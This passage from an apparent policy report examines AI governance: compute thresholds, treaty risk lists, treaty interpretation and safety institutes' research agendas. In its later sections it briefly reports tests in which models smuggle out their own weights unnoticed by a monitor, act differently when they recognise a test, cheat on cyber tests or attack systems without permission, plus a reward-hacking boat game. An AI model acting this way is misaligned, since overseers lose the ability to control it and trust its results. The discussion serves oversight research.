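This delay is a bad sign for a treaty. The Commission had the legal power to act alone, expert advice, and support from large member states, yet it had not changed the number almost a year and a half after the briefing plans became public. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as giving companies a stable rule during the first months of enforcement. Treaty parties would have similar reasons to wait, and they would also have to persuade more governments.

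### The American supercomputer controls

The United States had a similar experience with its export controls on powerful computers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists each increase in the limit. Officials raised it from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. In 2000 alone they raised it three times, to 20,000 million, 28,000 million and 85,000 million.

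The limit rose 436-fold in nine years, almost doubling each year on average. Training computation for the largest AI models has been growing about fivefold a year. To keep an AI agreement's threshold level with the frontier, the parties would have to raise it far more often than the American officials did, or in much larger steps.

Higher limits did not keep the controls effective, because by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary computers into a "cluster" that outperformed most supercomputers. Each machine was below the limit, so no limit on single machines could stop them. The government kept the measure until 2006, when it adopted a new one based on weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. According to the article, the old measure had no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

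The cluster problem is more like the problem of agents than the growth in training budgets. If the danger comes from many small models working together, changing the threshold for a single model will not help much. The comparison with the export controls is limited, though, because companies have less reason to fight the EU threshold. It triggers tests and paperwork, whereas the export controls blocked sales, so American manufacturers lost customers abroad when the limit was too low.

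American officials have since shown that they can act faster. Nvidia redesigned two AI chips to comply with the October 2022 export limits and sold the new versions in China. A year later, without needing any other government's consent, the Commerce Department banned those sales too, with a rule that took effect in less than a week.

### The case for keeping a threshold

Despite these faults, a compute threshold works even when nobody knows what the danger is. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers any model above it, even one whose worst ability nobody has thought of, whereas a capability test for pathogens finds only models that can help with pathogens. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make this one of their main arguments in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They add that compute is an objective measure and that governments can act on it before a dangerous ability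 appears.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, and suggest using broad capability tests to correct it. When a model reached a given level with less computation than earlier models needed, an expert panel would adjust the threshold. The panel would need only a rough measure of general ability, not tests for every possible danger. However, it could misjudge a model if developers had learned to beat the tests.

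Computation is also easier to observe than most alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that training a large model takes a great deal of electricity and specialised chips, which states can count and refuse to export. In one set of tests, a method based on signs such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tried it on operators who disguise their work.

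Checking a training run's exact compute total is much harder. According to Ansari, regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures from the companies. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. For now, an inspector might detect a large undeclared training run but would struggle to prove that a declared one used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 0.9 × 10²⁵.

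Critics of thresholds have not found an easy replacement. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call computation a poor proxy for the many harms a model can cause. They add that general-purpose models are hard to evaluate because testers must guess which uses matter, whereas they can check a model that screens job applicants on that one task. Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to real use. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects. That would suit purchasing agents, since the shops that use them are known businesses. It would do less about someone who grows a pathogen in secret, because the first visible effect might be an outbreak.

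Supervising how people use models is difficult for another reason. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computation during use, and finds that companies already sell or operate the underlying technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself, the party that a treaty between rivals would have to check. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes far more on users' privacy than counting the computation used in training.

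These difficulties support using a threshold as a first filter, which is also Ansari's view. But wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model has a strong incentive to ask for an exemption, as EU law allows, while the developer of a dangerous model that was missed has no incentive to report it and may not know about the danger. A regulator therefore has to find the dangerous model and bring it under the rules. The EU has given the Commission that power, but the Commission does not seem to have used it. In a treaty, the same power would allow an international body to designate a model from one state over that state's objections, and governments would probably find that harder to accept than a numerical threshold.

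## How could a written category make a regime miss a later danger?

Researchers can at least try to measure how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated, but a list of dangers has no such rate. The list may work well for years and then lack an entry for the danger that matters, and the officials best placed to notice may be busy with the dangers already on it.

The imaginary treaty of 2027 names CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Governments write testing duties for these three dangers, set budgets, hire specialists and draw up an incident form with a box for each. By 2032 the specialists have produced hundreds of results on the named dangers and almost nothing on any other. At a review conference, one delegate proposes adding collusion between AI agents, and another asks how many cases the inspectors have recorded. They have recorded none, because their form has no box for collusion,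 and the conference leaves the list unchanged.

On this account, the risk categories named in an agreement shape the duties it creates, and those duties shape staffing and reporting forms. The staff and forms then produce more evidence about the named risks than about others, and that evidence becomes the reason for keeping the same categories. The explanation depends on every one of these steps, and each is open to doubt.

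### Does naming three dangers exclude a fourth?

Lawyers would interpret a written category using Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, they read a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider later agreements between the parties and how the parties have applied the treaty. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating record to confirm that reading, or to find the meaning if the first reading is ambiguous or absurd. Judges apply the same rules to older treaties and to states outside the Convention. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice used the rules to interpret an 1858 treaty to which Nicaragua was a party, although Nicaragua had never joined the Convention.

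These rules support two readings of the list. A developer's lawyer can argue that the parties named three dangers and so chose to leave out the rest. An inspector's lawyer can reply that the parties wanted to prevent serious harm from AI and gave three examples of it.

The developer's argument is known as *a contrario*, and it has a mixed record. Yusuf and Peat (2017), who both then worked at the International Court of Justice, traced its use by that court and its predecessor in *A Contrario Interpretation in the Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*. The argument helped Lithuania in 1931, when the judges found that the country did not have to reopen a disused railway, partly because the relevant convention guaranteed free transit on a river and did not mention rail.

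In 2016, Colombia failed to persuade the International Court of Justice that a treaty ruled out something by not mentioning it. Colombia had given notice that it was leaving a treaty on settling disputes, and Nicaragua sued it one day before the departure took effect. The treaty protected cases filed before such a notice, so Colombia inferred that no state could file one afterwards. The Court pointed out that the treaty expressly stayed in force for a year after the notice. It would draw an inference from an omission only if the treaty's text, context and purpose supported it. Yusuf and Peat found that this kind of argument had never decided a case on its own. They also note that drafters sometimes include an item merely as a precaution, which implies nothing about the items they leave out.

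So a developer could not defeat a new testing duty just by pointing to the list. But if the article required states to test for "the following risks" and listed only three, the text would probably support that argument.

The negotiating record could matter too. If delegates had proposed listing manipulation as a risk and then dropped it, a company could cite their discussion as proof that they left it out on purpose. The record would contain no such discussion of a danger nobody had thought of. A court might therefore be more willing to apply the agreement to an unforeseen danger than to one the drafters considered and rejected.

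### What "including" changes

Drafters who want an open list usually write "including". In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ruled on how far that word extends a definition, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia under the 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism. The treaty defines "funds" as "assets of every kind", "including, but not limited to", bank credits, shares, bonds and similar items. The judges had to decide whether "funds" could also include weapons.

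They decided that the phrase extended the term beyond traditional financial assets to things such as gold, oil, artwork and cryptocurrency, but that it covered only resources provided for their monetary value. This excluded weapons and training camps. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, this interpretation removed most of Ukraine's case. International Law Blog's *Narrow Interpretation of the Term Funds* (2024) warns that the interpretation will make the treaty less effective against terrorism, but leaves open whether the drafters intended the limit.

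*Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* (2024) argues that the Court misread "assets of every kind". Because weapons have a price, Bhandari found it arbitrary that barrels of oil could count as funds but crates of ammunition could not. He also objected that "but not limited to", given where the drafters had placed it, introduced a list of documents, such as shares and bonds, and had nothing to do with the range of assets.

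"Including" therefore admits more things of the same kind, and a court decides from the examples what that kind is. If the AI treaty covered "serious risks from advanced AI, including CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks", a court might conclude that the three examples have sudden, large-scale harm in common. It would then readily include a model that sabotages satellites, but it might exclude agents that slowly push up the price of milk. If the drafters had added a slower harm, such as discrimination, the narrow reading would be much harder to defend.

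### When the meaning of a term grows

A regime may not need a new category if an old one can be interpreted more broadly. The best-known case is the dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to sail on the river for the purposes of "comercio", or commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, so Costa Rican boats had no right to carry tourists. Costa Rica wanted it to include nearly all dealings between people, even trips by officials who brought health care and schooling to the villages on the bank.

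The International Court of Justice rejected both positions. When a treaty is meant to last for a very long time and uses a generic term whose meaning the parties must have known was likely to change, the Court presumes that they intended the meaning to change. It therefore used the present meaning of commerce, which includes carrying passengers for money. But it also held that naming one purpose for a right in principle excludes all others, so police boats had no right of navigation under that article.

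Negotiators can't rely on judges to update a term's meaning every time. The Court mentioned cases in which it had kept the original meaning, including that of "dispute" in an 1836 treaty. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights (2011)*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that updating meanings was more familiar from human rights treaties than from general international law.

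"Loss of control" looks like a generic term whose meaning could expand over time in a treaty without an end date. The presumption that its meaning can expand would be weaker in a treaty that expired after five years, although the parties would then have to reconsider their list anyway. A strict definition would also limit expansion, because the Vienna rules give priority to a special meaning that the parties intended. If the parties adopted the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, the price-fixing agents would fall outside it because their owners can switch them off.

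So the first step of the story is weaker than it first appears, at least where drafters use broad terms without defining them. The main difficulty is how long a court ruling takes. Costa Rica went to court in September 2005 and got its judgment in July 2009. A developer that refused access for that long could release several generations of models. Most disagreements over testing would never reach a court, so in practice the list's meaning would depend on how a cautious official or a company lawyer read it at the time.

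### The purpose and the words that stand in for it

A legal term can be a poor proxy for the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this governance misspecification and borrows the idea from engineering. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which turned out to be a poor proxy for winning. They assumed that pursuing points would lead it to finish the race, but it learned to drive in tight circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, while it hit other boats and sometimes caught fire.

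The article's main illustration is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule of "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that don't burn diesel. If the purpose is to keep out loud music, it is under-inclusive, because anyone can carry in a speaker. When drones are later invented, the park keeper has to decide whether they count as vehicles.

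A well-drafted rule can still have either fault. Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, used the example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers can follow the limit and police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to "drive safely". A list of three dangers has the same attraction, because a company knows what to test for and an inspector can tell when it has failed to do so.

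The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how badly a law can fail when its definitions are too narrow. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and wrote detailed rules for them, but its definition of digital recordings excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the appeals court found that the law did not apply because the player copied its music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that this would all but destroy the law, but they rejected the industry's more inventive readings because the text was too clear. The law had become obsolete in less than six years. People who expect "loss of control" to cover every unforeseen danger should worry about a similar failure if a treaty defines the phrase as tightly.

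A list of dangers can fail as in the examples of Hart's drone and the MP3 player, when something new arrives that the words do not cover. The supercomputer export limits are a good comparison only for numerical thresholds, which become less useful steadily, so officials at least know which way to move them. A category like "cyberattack" doesn't become outdated in that way, since it will still describe a serious harm in 2035.

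A named danger is also less of a proxy than a numerical threshold is. Governments want to prevent chemical attacks, whereas nobody cares about FLOP for their own sake. But the list of dangers as a whole is a proxy for "serious harm from AI", and it fails when it leaves out a danger. Nobody can predict when that will happen. A scheduled adjustment might keep a threshold useful, but it wouldn't fix the list unless somebody had noticed the missing danger.

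Developers also evade categories differently from compute thresholds. A developer can stay under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by stopping a training run at 0.9 × 10²⁵. It can't make a model's advice on nerve agents fall just short of "chemical", but it can describe an awkward incident in words that fit none of the categories.

### A danger without a box

How legal duties could lead to lopsided evidence is a question for sociology more than law. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how people classify diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. They argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider unavoidable and dangerous, though not bad in itself. When schools sort students by standardised tests, for instance, they overlook skills that the tests don't measure. An inspectorate with a biology team, a cyber team and a control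 team might work in the same way. A virologist would document a near miss in virology carefully, but no one would be responsible for investigating odd food prices. Bowker and Star's cases cannot establish whether real safety institutes behave like this.

Most forms have a box marked "other", so a report that fits no named category can still be recorded. Bowker and Star found seven catch-all folders on one of their own computers, with names like "misc." and "fun". But reports filed this way often go uncounted, and the delegates of 2032 asked for a count. If 40 wholesalers complain about strange prices and a clerk files their complaints under "other" with 200 unrelated reports, someone has to read all 240 to see the pattern.

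Once people depend on a set of categories, changing it is slow. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in official statistics. Bowker and Star estimated the cost at several million dollars or more. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. A biology team might likewise oppose a new risk category that took a quarter of its budget, perhaps for good reasons.

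But the American categories did change, after people who identified as multiracial marched on Washington to demand it. Gay and lesbian campaigners had earlier persuaded psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Both groups could organise because they knew the old categories failed them. Shoppers who pay slightly too much for milk because AI agents collude do not know they have a complaint, so they cannot organise in the same way.

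A list could also improve the search for new dangers. Once a body has decided to test every model for help with pathogens, and how to do it, its senior staff don't have to reargue this each year and can spend the time on results they can't explain. A body without a list might chase whichever danger was last in the news. But a list only helps in this way if staff have time to spare. If the required tests take up every hour of 60 testers' time, nobody is free to look for new dangers, so it would be worth asking how many hours a regime leaves unassigned.

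The EU offers a little evidence that a regime can keep watching a danger that has no written category of its own. The AI Office was still following automated AI research long after the subject lost its own entry in the Code of Practice. But an office may find it easier to remember a danger that was once on its list.

### When finding nothing means something

The delegate who asked for a count had a sensible question, but zero cases can mean two very different things. If a danger would show up in a share *p* of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is:

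(1 − p)ⁿ

If a danger would appear in 1 per cent of tests, the chance that 300 tests would all miss it is only about 5 per cent. If those tests find nothing, the delegates have good reason to think that the danger would appear in fewer than 1 per cent of tests. With no tests, the chance of missing the danger is 100 per cent however common it is, so finding nothing is no evidence that it is rare. The delegate should have asked how many times anyone had run a test that could detect collusion.

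*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) warns that rules for a particular technology can lock in early designs, and that agencies then put off updating them because the procedure is burdensome. Dickinson prefers to rely on general law, which prohibits fraud whatever tool a person uses. Competition authorities could investigate the food market without an AI treaty, although they might struggle to prove an agreement between companies if nobody had told the agents to collude. General law is much less help with a pathogen, because a lawsuit after an outbreak comes too late. Dickinson is also writing about American courts, which hear almost any kind of claim, whereas no international court has such broad powers.

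A scandal can also push officials to act on things their lists don't cover. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary whose department banned Nvidia's redesigned chips, promised to control any further redesign for AI "the very next day". Nevada's legislature repealed the first American law on driverless cars after critics noticed that it also covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. These governments were correcting their own rules, but states took longer to deal with a gap in a treaty. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" did not cover a Soviet missile that came down before completing an orbit. The Soviet Union agreed to a ban on such missiles in 1979.

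A regime that acts only after a scandal will tend to respond to dangers that make news. A hospital that cannot open its patient records will get attention within hours, but a slow rise in food prices might take years to cause an outcry. If the first visible case of a danger is a catastrophe, the regime will have failed to prevent what it was meant to prevent.

### Blindness or a choice of priorities?

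Every regime neglects something, and a limited budget makes that reasonable. To show that a category made a regime miss a danger, a critic would need evidence that someone could have found the danger with the methods of the time, and that the category's wording stopped the regime from looking. Suppose that in 2033 investigators open the inspectors' files on the price-fixing agents.

| What the investigators find | What it would show |
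|---|---|
| A 2030 memo that compares collusion with cyber risks, gives reasons for postponing it and sets a date to reconsider | A choice of priorities, even if it turned out to be wrong |
| A developer's letter refusing access because collusion is not on the list, sent after a university had published evidence of it | Blindness that the legal text caused |
| Forty complaints under "other" that nobody had read together | Blindness that the form probably caused |
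| A request for more testers, which governments refused for named and unnamed dangers alike | A shortage of money |
| No sign of the danger in these files or anywhere else | Nothing about the list, since a regime without one would probably have missed the danger too |

The case would be stronger if another body with a similar budget and a broader mandate had caught the agents in 2030. The list would then be a more likely explanation for the miss than bad luck.

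The EU's Code also allows a test of whether wording shifts attention over time, because its drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list in March 2025 and kept manipulation on it. Researchers could compare how much work companies did on each risk before and after the change. If work on discrimination fell while complaints from the people affected did not, that would suggest the wording had shifted attention, unless companies had changed their priorities because earlier tests found little. Finding more evidence about the named dangers would prove little by itself, since the drafters chose risks partly because people already knew how to assess them.

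## Do the categories steer safety institutes toward what is easy to measure?

The inspectors who overlook price-fixing agents are imaginary, but governments have run safety institutes since 2023, and we can partly check the story against their plans and publications. Critics suspect a streetlight effect, meaning that researchers may look for risks where measurement is easy instead of where the danger is most likely to lie, like the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because he can see better there.

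This question combines two claims: that the dangers named in official texts determine what the institutes work on, and that the institutes put most of their effort into dangers that are easy to test. Either could be true without the other. An institute might take its whole programme from a treaty and still spend years on the danger that is hardest to measure, or it might ignore every treaty and test whatever can be scored quickly and automatically.

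### What the institutes work on

*Our Research Agenda*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, sets out six areas of work: cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (which includes chemical and biological risks), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" (the effects of widespread AI use) and "human influence" (manipulation and emotional attachment). The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

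The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has a narrower remit. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's national security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" comes close to restricting attention to risks that are convenient to test. Loss of control is not among the examples. The centre also evaluates foreign models, including for back doors, and represents American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

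The EU AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office also hires outside experts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six lots, five of them for specific risks. The contractors hold workshops on how each harm could occur and help develop tests for it.

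| Danger | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office's tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Own area | Named | Own lot |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Part of dual-use science | Named | Own lot, as CBRN |
| Loss of control | Own area | Not named | Own lot |
| Manipulation | Own area | Only foreign influence through rivals' AI systems | Own lot |
| Effects across society | Own area | Not named | Own lot, as "sociotechnical risks" |
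| Fraud and other crime | Own area | Not named | No lot of its own |
| Bias | Not named as an area | Not named | No lot of its own |

None of these headings mentions how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore and Japan, together with Britain, led a joint exercise on this problem, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It is close to the concern that Guterres raised in Bridgetown about African languages and Caribbean creoles. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also calls for field tests of AI's effects on work, misinformation and privacy, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

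### The network's change of name

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they undertook to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to minimise harm.

A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which had to keep pace with the technology, and links good testing to public trust and adoption. The new name replaces a stated purpose, safety, with a method that could serve several purposes, including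 selling AI.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The members reasoned that new testers would probably start with automated tests. The network may cover the other kinds later.

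They also recognised the danger in this choice. The guidance warns of the streetlight effect, in which automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so that a stand-in displaces what testers want to know. They recommend deciding separately for each test whether automatic grading suits it, and checking a sample of the grades against human judgement.

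### Do official texts set the agendas?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from the EU. Four of the tender's lots have the same names as the four mandatory risks in the Code of Practice. The Act's articles contain no such list, so the officials who wrote the tender apparently took these headings from the Code or its drafts. Contractors are now doing the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes how a research nonprofit will test how much AI could help malicious people with CBRN weapons and regularly brief the Commission on the results. The Commission is thus funding specialists to produce a steady supply of evidence about the four risks the Code already names.

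The Commission was behind both the Code and the tender, however, so both may simply reflect its existing priorities. It also paid for work on a fifth subject, sociotechnical risk, which is not on the Code's mandatory list. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes a consultancy's ongoing work on models and evaluations of this risk.

Declarations seem to have much less influence than the Code. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which both mention loss of control, but its centre's mandate does not. Britain's agenda goes further than either text. The first tests that UK AISI described, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, which is close to Bletchley's list. But the British government hosted that summit and set up the institute in the same month, so the resemblance is little evidence that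 the declaration influenced the tests.

Legal duties also matter to companies. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, if they affect business results, or "if regulation forces us". A binding list would therefore probably steer testing more strongly than the declarations have.

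Ease of measurement can also influence the list itself, as it did when the drafters of the EU's Code chose its mandatory risks.

### Why some dangers are easier to test

A model passes a cyber test if it breaks into the system and fails if it doesn't. In one study, UK AISI put seven models on two simulated networks and measured how far each got through a long sequence of attacks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), by May 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Testers can repeat the same attack on the next model and compare results. By 2025, UK AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests.

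Loss of control has no single pass mark, so UK AISI divides it into smaller abilities. It built 50 tasks for one of these, self-replication. In one task, a model must smuggle out a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests measure whether a model can copy itself when asked. It is much harder to test whether a model would do so unasked, because a rare behaviour may not appear in a few hundred trials, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

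In biology, testers often ask a model hundreds of questions and use software to score the answers. This is quick and safe, but it measures what the model knows, whereas uplift depends on what a person achieves with the model's help. Other biology tests have the same limit. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, although further training might undo it. This finding covers the models' abilities but not how much a novice could do with them.

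To measure uplift directly, researchers need two groups of people, one with internet access only and one with a model as well. If *p₁* is the share of the first group that completes a harmless practice task and *p₂* the share of the second, the uplift is *p₂* − *p₁*. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. Researchers need about 196 people in each group if the model raises success from 10 to 20 per cent, and almost 700 if it raises success only to 15 per cent. At four weeks of laboratory work per person, even the smaller study would take about 30 years of participants' time, and a new model might appear before the researchers finished.

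Institutes are nevertheless moving in this direction. UK AISI has planned studies that compare how well unskilled people do at cyber tasks with and without AI. On 24 November 2026 the American centre asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's new term for AI.

Tests of manipulation need people too. UK AISI's large experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, published in *Science* in December 2025, showed that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Researchers can measure such a shift fairly quickly with an experiment built around a conversation. Measuring whether a year with an AI companion makes someone lonelier takes longer, because researchers must follow people for a year and find comparable people who didn't use one.

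Effects across society are even harder to measure because there is no economy without AI to compare against. UK AISI has studied what tasks AI agents perform by analysing 177,000 tools made for them. This kind of analysis can show that agents are spreading into purchasing or finance, but not whether shoppers are paying more as a result. Concentration of power is similarly hard to measure.

### What the counts show

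*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, mostly from companies and universities rather than safety institutes. In 170 of them, or 81 per cent, the designers had fixed both the danger and the ways to provoke it in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known danger, and five tested problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers rarely used. Only two could find dangers that nobody had foreseen. One of those two placed models together and found that they could show herd behaviour. This kind of test might catch price-fixing agents.

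Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass rates, which can hide large differences in risk. For example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate. The scores are similar, but real users make requests involving hate more often. After adjusting for this, Yu and colleagues estimated about one harmful answer on self-harm and seven on hate per 100,000 requests.

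These results support the claim that convenient tests attract effort, but another count complicates the claim that official categories direct that effort. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies in the EU's Code. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model invents facts, and 31.2 per cent tested its reliability. None tested whether a model could evade oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. Most of these benchmarks were older than the Code and had other purposes, and the six did not include the specialised biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic used. The count therefore shows what was convenient to publish, but it shows very little about the institutes' own tests.

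Dangers from several agents acting together get more attention than the price-fixing example might suggest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that nine of the 40 benchmarks it examines mainly cover safety among multiple agents. All nine keep the agents in closed environments with limited tools, so they may miss what happens in a real market.

An institute's list of publications is the closest thing to a count of its own work. UK AISI published 74 blog posts from the start of 2025 to 26 October 2026. The table sorts each post under one main subject, based on its title and summary.

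| Main subject | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and misbehaving models | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Cyberattack and defence | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguards and model security | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Human influence | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Effects across society | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fraud and other crime | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and general reports | 14 | 13 | 27 |

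Of the 40 posts about a particular danger, 29 concern cyber, chemical and biological risks or loss of control. Some placements are debatable. Four posts in the top row describe models that cheated on cyber tests or attacked systems without permission, and moving them to the cyber row would make the two rows almost equal. The number of posts is also a poor guide to staff time, especially for biology, because the institute keeps much of its biology work secret and its public agenda gives no details.

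Even so, ease of measurement does not fully explain the table. If it did, cyber would be far ahead of loss of control. In a job notice for a team to close the gap, UK AISI said its models of how AI agents could cause harm were far less developed than those for cyber and for chemical and biological risks. Grants follow a similar pattern. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making models behave as intended, reached £27 million with its partners' contributions. A separate programme on risks across society made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Alignment is hard to measure, but it concerns a danger that most of the official texts name.

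The streetlight effect is easier to see within a subject. For loss of control, the institute can more easily test whether an agent escapes from a closed environment, which has a clear answer, than whether people would notice that they were gradually losing control of an organisation. Its test for criminal misuse sends models requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and another model grades each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures willingness to help, but not whether the advice would work, and the institute acknowledges that the test covers only single written requests.

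### Politics, staff, access and severity

Other explanations could produce much the same pattern, and bias helps separate them. Bias is among the easiest dangers to test. One benchmark that Prandi and colleagues used contains 58,492 questions about it, all suitable for automatic scoring. A lack of measures therefore cannot explain why bias is not one of the British institute's six areas, or why the American mandate does not name it.

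Politics explains the institutes' focus better than ease of measurement does. Britain's institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

The American body was still called the AI Safety Institute in December 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It took its present name after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner described the order in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). The latest change looks cosmetic, since the Commerce Department's 2025 announcement already included the phrase about "demonstrable risks", according to SSTI, an American science policy organisation.

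Even so, political control may be growing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber officials. The White House had also made cyber a priority directly. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, President Trump told the centre in his AI Action Plan to help protect American companies from AI security risks, including hackers.

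Developers feel similar pressure. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. Developers had regularly published figures on these impacts until 2023, so they knew how to measure them. By contrast, the study attributes the gap on privacy and content moderators' working conditions mostly to a lack of reliable methods. Better tests would solve that problem, but dangers would still go untested where the reluctance is political.

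Staffing probably affects how institutes work more than which dangers they choose to study. Few organisations can build credible tests for biological weapons. The AI Office and the American centre both hired SecureBio (2026), so a weakness in its methods could affect testing at both. Britain's institute, however, employs social scientists as well as cyber experts and biologists, and can study manipulation if it chooses.

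Access influences safety institutes' work more than the categories do. A company can lend testers a model before release, but studying the model's effects on users requires records of how people use it, which are private and commercially sensitive. Britain's institute has no regulatory power and the American centre relies on voluntary agreements, so both can examine only what companies agree to show them. This favours tests of models over studies of society, whichever risks the official texts name. The EU can demand documents and access, so it could become an exception.

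Severity also explains part of the pattern. An institute that looks for severe harm made worse by advanced models would have good reason to start with pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control even if no declaration had named them. It is less clear why concentration of power is not a separate area among Britain's six, since the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. The reason may be that it is hard to measure, but it is also an awkward subject for an institute that depends on the largest AI companies for access.

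On this evidence, politics and judgements of severity mostly determine which dangers an institute studies, while ease of measurement and access shape how it studies them. In the EU, where the categories come from a code tied to law, the official wording also visibly influences spending.

### Are other harms crowded out?

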